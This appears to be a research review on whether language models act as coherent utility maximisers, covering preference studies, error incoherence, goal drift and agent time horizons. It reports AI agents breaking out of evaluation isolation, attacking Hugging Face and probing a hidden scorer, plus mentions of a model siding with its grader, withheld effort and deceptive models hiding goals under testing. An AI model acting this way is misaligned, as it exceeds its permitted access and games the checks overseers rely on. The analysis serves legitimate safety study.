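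Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the ranking would affect the quality of a model's work. They asked each model to write an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two texts was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

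| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to make an effort against not urging it | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The figure for high-ranked outcomes is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The other comparisons showed that the judges could recognise better work and that the models could produce it, which rules out the simplest explanations for the lack of a reliable effect.

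In the effort comparison, both versions promised money for treatment at a children's hospital, but the models wrote better when the prompt urged them to. Without that encouragement, they had not been doing all they could to win the money. This counts against the objection that we should expect equal quality because a maximiser with no reason to save effort would do its best for any outcome it liked.

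The harmful outcomes complicate this a little, because a promised consequence can change the quality of the work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the effect may come from a learned reluctance to help with harm. They also report that an earlier study by Slama and colleagues (2026) found that preferences predicted a model's donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well it did its tasks. A fitted utility function may predict what a model recommends without predicting how hard it works.

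### Order, wording and role

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues examined how much trivial details of a prompt's format can affect a language model. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages. They also introduced typos, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the question after long extracts from programming tasks. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

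That is reassuring about the broad ranking, but the outcomes range from a gift of $10 to an asteroid impact. Two rankings can agree on almost every comparison between such different outcomes and still disagree about which of two similar outcomes is better. The tests also covered only two models from one company.

The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split. They argued that choosing the same letter in both orders is how models express indifference when the prompt doesn't let them abstain. Averaging made the answers fit a utility function much better.

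But a model with a preferential gap, like Thornley's chooser between the egg and the wedding album, might also default to answering "A". Averaging gives the same result for a gap as for indifference, although only indifference is compatible with a utility function. Thornley's test of making one option slightly better would help to distinguish them.

Changing the role a model plays affects its utilities far more than changing the wording does. The researchers also began the prompt with a sentence asking a model to answer as a particular American politician. Its utilities when answering as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The utilities measured without such a sentence may therefore belong to the assistant character that the model plays by default.

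### Making models do what they choose

All these outcomes were hypothetical, and people often say they would choose one thing and then choose another. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by making models carry out the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging in capability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial the model read two tasks, wrote its choice on the first line and then started work.

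| Choice | Trials per model | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter or a longer version of the same task | 900 | Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative |
| Two questions like those on the website Quora | 900 | Models preferred open-ended reflection and explaining concepts to ethical judgements and product recommendations |
| Two tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic professional assignments | 720 | Models preferred scientific and technical work to real estate |

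The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals, and the creative ones were inventing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms. One version always had twice as many items as the other. The difference between tedious and creative tasks was larger in more capable models, most clearly among the nine models that always reason before they answer.

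To create the questions, the researchers first let the models write about anything. A model labelled 84 per cent of the 400 resulting essays contemplative. The researchers then had a model invent questions that might prompt such essays and mixed these with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the invented questions to every other kind. In this experiment, what models did without instructions predicted what they chose when they had to pick one of two options. A fit to one type of question cannot show this.

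Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues measure preference strength in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. A high risk of an unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points, equivalent to odds of about six to one against the model choosing it.

The researchers measured consistency by counting cycles among triplets of questions. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate, and stronger preferences. These results agree with Mazeika and colleagues' findings on transitivity and decisiveness, but they come from new material and from choices that had consequences.

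The result is less secure for professional tasks because the order of the options affected the models' choices. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two tasks by odds of 257 to one. Since the order was random, its choices between tasks were close to random too, and random choices produce many cycles. When the researchers left out models with a strong bias towards one position, the correlation weakened only to −0.60 for Quora questions. For professional tasks it weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

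Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a choice that depends on position is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring how coherent the models are. But on the limiting reading, coherence should keep increasing after models have learned to read both options properly, and the professional tasks provide little evidence of that.

The study also leaves much of what *Utility Engineering* claimed untested. It has no lotteries, so it doesn't test whether models maximise expected utility. The researchers compared each question only with the nine others in its group, so their data can show that a model ranks the ten questions in a group consistently, but not that it ranks all 200 consistently.

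It is also unclear how much the models' choices reveal. Experimenters make people accept what they choose so that a careless choice leaves them worse off. Nobody knows whether sorting 160 words leaves a model worse off. The choice does determine what the model does next, which was not true of the choices involving the kayak and the horse.

### Inferring costs from diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested four models on medical decisions, which involve real uncertainty. They gave each model descriptions of patients and asked it to decide whether the patient had a disease or to defer. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model how likely the disease was. They then looked for the penalties for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral that would best explain the model's decisions.

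Suppose the costs are 4 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of disease is 0.3, the expected costs are

$$0.7 \times 1 = 0.7 \text{ (diagnose)}, \quad 0.3 \times 4 = 1.2 \text{ (rule out)}, \quad 0.5 \text{ (defer)},$$

so the model should defer. With these costs, a maximiser rules out the disease when its probability is below 0.125, diagnoses it above 0.5, and defers in between. The researchers' consistency score is the percentage of decisions that match such a rule.

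Wang and colleagues found that many models were fairly consistent but far from perfectly so, which they summarise as only moderate internal coherence. The score needs careful interpretation, because a model that defers in 80 per cent of cases, for whatever reason, will match a rule of always deferring 80 per cent of the time. The method has an advantage over fitting utilities for 500 separate outcomes, because three cost parameters are too few to fit arbitrary answers.

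All four models had trouble describing the costs that best explained their own decisions, and adopting different costs when a prompt specified them. This is compatible with the as-if reading, because an agent need not be able to report its utility function. But asking a model what it values may give a poor description of how it decides.

### Whether stated beliefs match decisions

Inferring costs this way works only if a model acts on the probability it states. The same group had tested this a few months earlier in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked whether a model's decision contains information about the patient that its stated probability leaves out.

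Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, 20 of whom have it. Of the other 60, 10 have it. Anyone who knows the model's decision can therefore estimate a patient's chance more accurately than the model did, since it is 50 per cent for patients with a diagnosis and about 17 per cent for the rest. The model must have used information in its decision that it didn't include in its estimate.

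The test works for any utility function that depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill, and it allows for random variation in the choices. The researchers excluded utilities that depend on other details of the case because those utilities could explain any behaviour, as in Shah's construction.

All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the average squared error by about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and about 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. The reduction for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was about 6 per cent, so longer reasoning made little difference on average.

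A second requirement is that as the stated probability rises, decisions shift towards the ones that make more sense if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this requirement, and one clearly violated it. The results for the other six were compatible with decisions that sometimes didn't respond to the probability at all.

The researchers also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with one another. If 30 per cent of patients smoke, and the risk is 0.4 for smokers and 0.1 for everyone else, the overall risk must be $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. Models typically broke this rule by much more than a standard statistical program did. Models whose decisions matched their stated beliefs well did not necessarily follow the rule more closely.

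These failures rule out a maximiser that actually holds the probabilities it states, but not one that holds other probabilities and reports them inaccurately. For the strongest models, though, the discrepancy is small enough that the stated probability remains a useful guide to what they will do.

### Distance from the best answer

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, measure how much utility a model loses by not giving the best answers. They call this *rational value risk*:

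$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}[U(\text{best answer})] - \mathbb{E}[U(\text{model's answer})].$$

In mathematics and programming, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, so $\mathcal{R}$ is the model's error rate. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was 0.042 on school-level arithmetic problems and 0.885 on competition mathematics. The model's aims were the same in both tests and the competition problems were harder, so the higher error rate doesn't show that the model was less rational.

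Open-ended conversation has no correct answer, so Qian and He used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the benchmark in place of a perfectly rational one. With another model as judge, the four models they compared on one set of conversations lost between 0.12 and 0.22 relative to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which may itself be far from the maximum.

The experiments are more informative about the effect of extra computation, which brings a model closer to the maximum, though each addition helps less. When Llama 3.1 8B took the most common of 32 answers instead of choosing from two, its loss on a set of mathematics problems fell from 0.451 to 0.212. Tülu 3, another small model, had a loss of 0.858 on the arithmetic problems without written reasoning, 0.152 with up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, and 0.123 with up to 2,048.

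This is what the limiting reading predicts, but the examiner chose the utility function. If utility means giving correct answers, a more capable model is by definition closer to maximising it. Russell and Subramanian's standard would instead compare each model with the best program for the same machine.

### Better maximisers or better imitators

The experiments support a narrow version of the limiting reading. More capable models rank described outcomes more consistently, and their answers about lotteries come closer to expected utility. Part of this pattern also appears when models have to carry out the tasks they choose. There is much less evidence that the rankings increasingly control what models do. Zhou and Ackerman found no effect of the rankings on the quality of the models' work, and the medical studies tested too few models to establish a trend.

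The trend in consistency has more than one possible cause. In Wang and colleagues' data, a model's release date predicted its rate of cycles about as well as its capability did. Newer models differ in training methods as well as capability, so changes in training, rather than greater capability, might have made them more consistent.

The main rival explanation is that larger models are better at imitating consistent human text. People who write about illness, money and disasters mostly agree on which outcomes are worse. A model that predicts such text more accurately will also reproduce their ranking more accurately, so its answers will contain fewer preference cycles.

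Imitation would explain several findings that the utility-maximiser model doesn't predict. Under expected utility theory, two agents can want completely different things, yet Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities became more alike, and they suggested shared training text as a cause. Imitation would also explain why larger models discount the future as people do, and why naming a politician changes the ranking.

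Wang and colleagues think training doesn't easily explain some of the preferences, since developers want assistants that will do dull work. But people have written a lot about disliking dull work, and a model could have learned the attitude from them. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no access to models that had completed only the first stage of training, on text. Zhou and Ackerman's result fits poorly with both explanations, because a good imitation of a person would presumably write better for a cause the person cared about.

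The Allais paradox would be a useful test. Many people violate the independence axiom when given its choices, so a model that is getting better at imitating people should keep violating it, while a model approaching expected utility maximisation should stop. Researchers would have to disguise the problem, since it probably appears in the models' training data.

The two explanations can also both be true, because a faithful imitation of a consistent person behaves as if it had that person's utility function. The difference matters when the model changes roles, because a utility function fitted to the default assistant may predict little of the model's behaviour after a prompt or a long conversation has led it to play someone else.

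## Whether AI agents pursue aims consistently over long tasks, 2023 to 2026

A language model can rank outcomes consistently when asked one question at a time and still lose track of its aim during a task that takes hours. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function would keep the same aim throughout. If AI systems come closer to this model as they become more capable, as the limiting reading claims, then more capable agents should also hold their aims more steadily.

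### The hot mess conjecture

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), proposes that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He pointed to people, who are cleverer than other animals but keep changing their goals and sabotaging their own plans. When language models did something unexpected, he almost never saw them pursuing a rival goal. Their mistakes were badly conceived and depended on details such as the wording of the prompt.

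Neither intelligence nor coherence has an accepted measure, so Sohl-Dickstein collected opinions. Four scientists listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. He asked the second group how well a single fixed utility function explains each entity's behaviour, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. He didn't tell any of them his hypothesis.

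In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, whether they were living creatures, organisations or machine-learning models. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and he called the survey a pilot. A contributor to the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a later critique, pointed out that the survey question mixes having simple goals with having parts that don't work against each other. Someone with a job, three children and a vegetable garden is harder to describe by one utility function than a sea anemone is, but may manage all three well. Sohl-Dickstein also warned that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and seem less so only because it does more things that people don't understand.

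He also noted that an agent can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent, because its effectiveness is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30 per cent has an effectiveness of 30. Readers similarly objected that a powerful agent need not be coherent to harm a weaker one; people, for example, drove the dodo to extinction without sharing a goal.

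### Two ways to be wrong

Three years later a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the error in a model's average answer across repeated attempts. Variance measures how far its attempts scatter around that average. *Error incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

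Suppose two models repair the same program, and 12 automatic tests check each repair. Model A always passes eight of the tests but fails each of the other four on 75 per cent of its attempts. Model B fails each of the 12 on 25 per cent of its attempts. Both fail three tests on average. A test that a model fails with probability $q$ adds $q^2$ to the squared bias and $q(1-q)$ to the variance, so the totals are as follows:

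| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 \times 0.75^2 = 2.25$ | $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$ | 3 | 25% |
| B | $12 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$ | $12 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 2.25$ | 3 | 75% |

Someone who has seen a few repairs by each model knows where to look for model A's next fault, but not for model B's.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues split the error in a model's answer probabilities into bias and variance. On a question with two options, a model might give the right option a probability of 0.9 on half of its attempts and 0.1 on the rest. Its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, is 1.20, of which 0.51 is variance, so its error incoherence is 42 per cent. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.3 every time has the same average error but an error incoherence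 of zero.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and a set of questions about AI safety. The team usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In a revised summary of their paper, they call this their most robust finding. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models showed almost the same pattern at every size, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

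Longer reasoning may go with more incoherence because models think longer about harder questions. To test this, the researchers also compared attempts at the *same* question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* replies that this may still be a fact about the questions. A short argument might make only one or two of the answer options look plausible, while a long argument can be found for any of them. If so, the correlation would be real but would reveal little about the models.

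Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so long reasoning doesn't always make a model's answers less consistent. One possible explanation in the paper is that larger budgets leave more room to notice and correct mistakes.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduced incoherence too. If a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging three independent answers cuts the variance to 0.1 and the error incoherence from 75 to 50 per cent. An agent often can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

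The effect of model size is less clear. When the researchers sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, errors on the easy questions became less incoherent as models grew. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the researchers called this trend noisy. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that in the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

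Larger models still made fewer errors in every group. Incoherence rises whenever bias shrinks faster than variance. For example, if a larger model cuts squared bias from 0.30 to 0.03 and variance from 0.30 to 0.10, total error falls from 0.60 to 0.13 while incoherence rises from 50 to 77 per cent.

Hägele and colleagues saw this most clearly in an artificial task, where they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means the larger networks had learned the target but still didn't reach it reliably.

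### Scattered errors and stable aims

The paper concludes that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like an industrial accident than by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. That doesn't follow from the measurements alone, because a system with a stable aim can still make scattered errors. A chess player who always plays to win may lose one game through a careless pawn move and the next through an unsound sacrifice. The networks in the artificial task are another example, since they all imitated a program with the same fixed target.

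Consistent errors don't require a wrong aim either. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is misinformed, and all its error is bias. This is the point of the critique's distinction between what a model cannot do and what it is disposed to do.

Its author also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is incoherent, but this is no reason to think it won't pursue goals that conflict with ours. A single pass-or-fail test shows why error incoherence can mislead. If the model fails with probability $q$, its error incoherence is $q(1-q)/q = 1-q$, which is the pass rate. A model that passes 99 per cent of the time therefore has an error incoherence of 99 per cent.

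In the discussion, the *Hot Mess of AI* team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of their blog post had overstated the implications. The abstract on the conference listing uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The team still maintained that a model whose errors are mostly variance is safer, because any unintended goal it pursues is unlikely to stay the same across copies or from hour to hour. They added that the errors of a model secretly working towards its own goal would show up as bias, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

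This is true only if the model acts on that goal during the test. A model with the goal of avoiding shutdown would have no reason to answer chemistry questions differently, so its errors would reflect only its knowledge of chemistry. The critic likewise expects a deceptive model to look friendly but incoherent while researchers are measuring it.

One commenter offered a better argument for the paper's relevance. A highly competent system with the wrong objective would know which action serves that objective and would normally choose it every time, so its failures would be consistent. Errors that are mostly variance are therefore some evidence against such a system, but only weak evidence on the hardest questions, where incoherence was highest and the models were least competent. Another commenter pointed out that a competent system may also vary its actions deliberately, because the best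 strategy sometimes involves randomising, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step as it produces text, and almost no dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. The critique objects that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably finds some that do. Hägele and colleagues accept this and say that developers have to work for every such property. It is still disputed whether training on long tasks makes a model a reliable optimiser before it gives the model the right objective. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a single measure of incoherence can't guide developers' efforts, because it combines failures with different causes and remedies.

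### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Measuring error incoherence requires a right answer to compare a model's answers with. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it has a goal. Like the earlier test for agents and devices, their measure draws on Dennett's intentional stance, but it gives a degree of goal-directedness rather than a probability that the system is an agent.

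The observer considers a range of imperfect maximisers. Each chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,EU(a,s)}$, where $EU$ is expected utility and $\beta$ sets how reliably the maximiser picks the better action. For a single decision with $n$ options, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

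where $\pi_\beta$ is the imperfect maximiser and the average is over what the system actually does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is the advantage of the best such prediction over a random guess.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Giving each direction equal probability yields an average log probability of −0.69. The best-fitting imperfect maximiser also goes for the cheese 80 per cent of the time and yields −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative and avoiding cheese is just as predictable.

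These differences add up over many decisions. If the first mouse made 100 separate choices, its total would be about 19, which means those choices would be more than a hundred million times as likely if it were pursuing the goal as if it were choosing at random. A long task can therefore give strong evidence of a goal even if the agent often makes mistakes.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff and an unpredictable wind. As they made an agent choose at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target area, even a perfect agent's score fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when they used whichever utility function best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal predicted its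 path better than the one the researchers gave it.

They also proved that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term aim without waiting for the final outcome, but that evidence can't establish how far ahead the aim extends.

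The measure depends on which outcomes the observer includes. Every deterministic system gets the highest possible score when its own actions are treated as the outcomes, for the reason Shah gave about twitching robots. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. The score also applies only to the situations tested, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different surroundings.

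In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure better suited to language models. They tested models on the separate skills a task requires, worked out how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task, and compared that with its actual performance. A model that measures blocks accurately when asked, but only guesses their sizes when it has to build the tallest tower, isn't using all its ability for the goal. Most of the models they tested didn't use their full ability, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately. That fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models often hold back effort, but neither result shows how an aim changes over time.

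### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how consistently a language model pursued a goal while managing a simulated investment fund's shares over many trading quarters. Its instructions gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while emails and news articles pushed it towards another, such as profit. None of the messages directly told it to change its goal.

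If $\phi_b$ is the share of the budget that the model invests in line with its goal when nobody is pressing it, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure, the drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

A model scores 0.2 if it invests 80 per cent of its budget correctly without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds.

All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most with the profit goal, scoring above 0.9. Telling the models that profit was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

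The high scores do not necessarily mean that the models' deeper aims changed. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, for example by explaining how a change of strategy would help pension funds. A model whose deeper aim is to be helpful might change its investments for that reason, so its investment goal would appear to drift even though its deeper aim stayed the same.

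A harder version of the test avoids some of this ambiguity. The model first had to pursue profit for a set period, as a step towards reducing emissions, and then switch back. More models failed to switch back when the first phase lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens of text, though it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold. Models were generally worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones.

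Arike and colleagues tested why models drift by replacing the first phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they filled the first phase with examples of the model giving meaningless replies, models tended to keep giving them. This suggests that models drift because they continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

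In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started to buy the wrong shares after taking over records that GPT-4o mini had produced. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on this study, argues that pressure from the context can undermine agents' goals. It also cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which even capable models can fail catastrophically over more than 20 million tokens.

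An agent with a fixed utility function would use the earlier trades only as information about its present position. The weaker models also imitated them to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved much more like a maximiser, as the limiting reading predicts, but this was one model in one artificial setting. Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer models because it is too easy for them.

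### Tasks that take people a day

Newer agents can keep working for longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer time horizons.

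Critics of the hot mess paper see this trend as a strong objection, since nobody can finish a long project without keeping its parts working together. If a task takes 1,000 steps and any serious mistake ruins it, an agent that succeeds half the time makes such a mistake only about once in 1,400 steps. An agent that can find and repair its mistakes may make them more often, but the repairs also keep the work on course.

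The two measurements are compatible because a time horizon depends on how often an agent fails, while error incoherence depends on whether its failures resemble one another. An agent might go from completing one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks while its remaining failures become more varied. Finishing a task shows that the agent can work toward one goal for the length of that task. It doesn't show that the agent has a lasting goal of its own, because the user supplies the goal and an automatic check often defines success.

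### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked, more than stealing the answers. According to Levine, the goal of attacking the site came from another AI agent, not a human.

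Someone who finds the utility-maximiser model useful can read this as sustained pursuit of an aim. The agents took many steps towards something their developers hadn't asked for, and sought information and access as means to it, much as Omohundro predicted. As with the late o3 checkpoint that sided with its grader, a short rule, "Find out what the scorer rewards", would have predicted much of what they did.

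A sceptic can read the same events as behaviour tied to one context. The agents were in an evaluation with a hidden scorer, and their records filled with messages from other agents already working on the attack. The fund experiment suggests that models tend to continue such patterns. The 700 participants are also weaker evidence than 700 independent cases would be, because they read one another's messages. About 500 others didn't join, which is hard to explain if all the agents had the same strong aim.

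If we treat joining as the error and the agents as repeated attempts by one model, the probability of error was 0.58, so error incoherence was 42 per cent. The figure would be the same whether 700 agents shared a lasting aim or each simply followed the messages in front of it, so we can't use it to tell which happened.

A safe simulation could help distinguish the two readings. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, most should lose interest in the attack once researchers give them a full description of how the scorer works. If they were following one another, removing the other agents' messages should have a larger effect than the description. To test whether an aim persists outside its original context, researchers could give the same agents an unrelated job, with their memories intact but no visible scorer, and see whether they still look for one.

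Investigators of the real incident had to rely largely on the reasoning that the agents wrote down. This reasoning can show what an agent considered before it acted, but it may not be what caused the action, and it can't show what the agent would have done in a situation it never faced.
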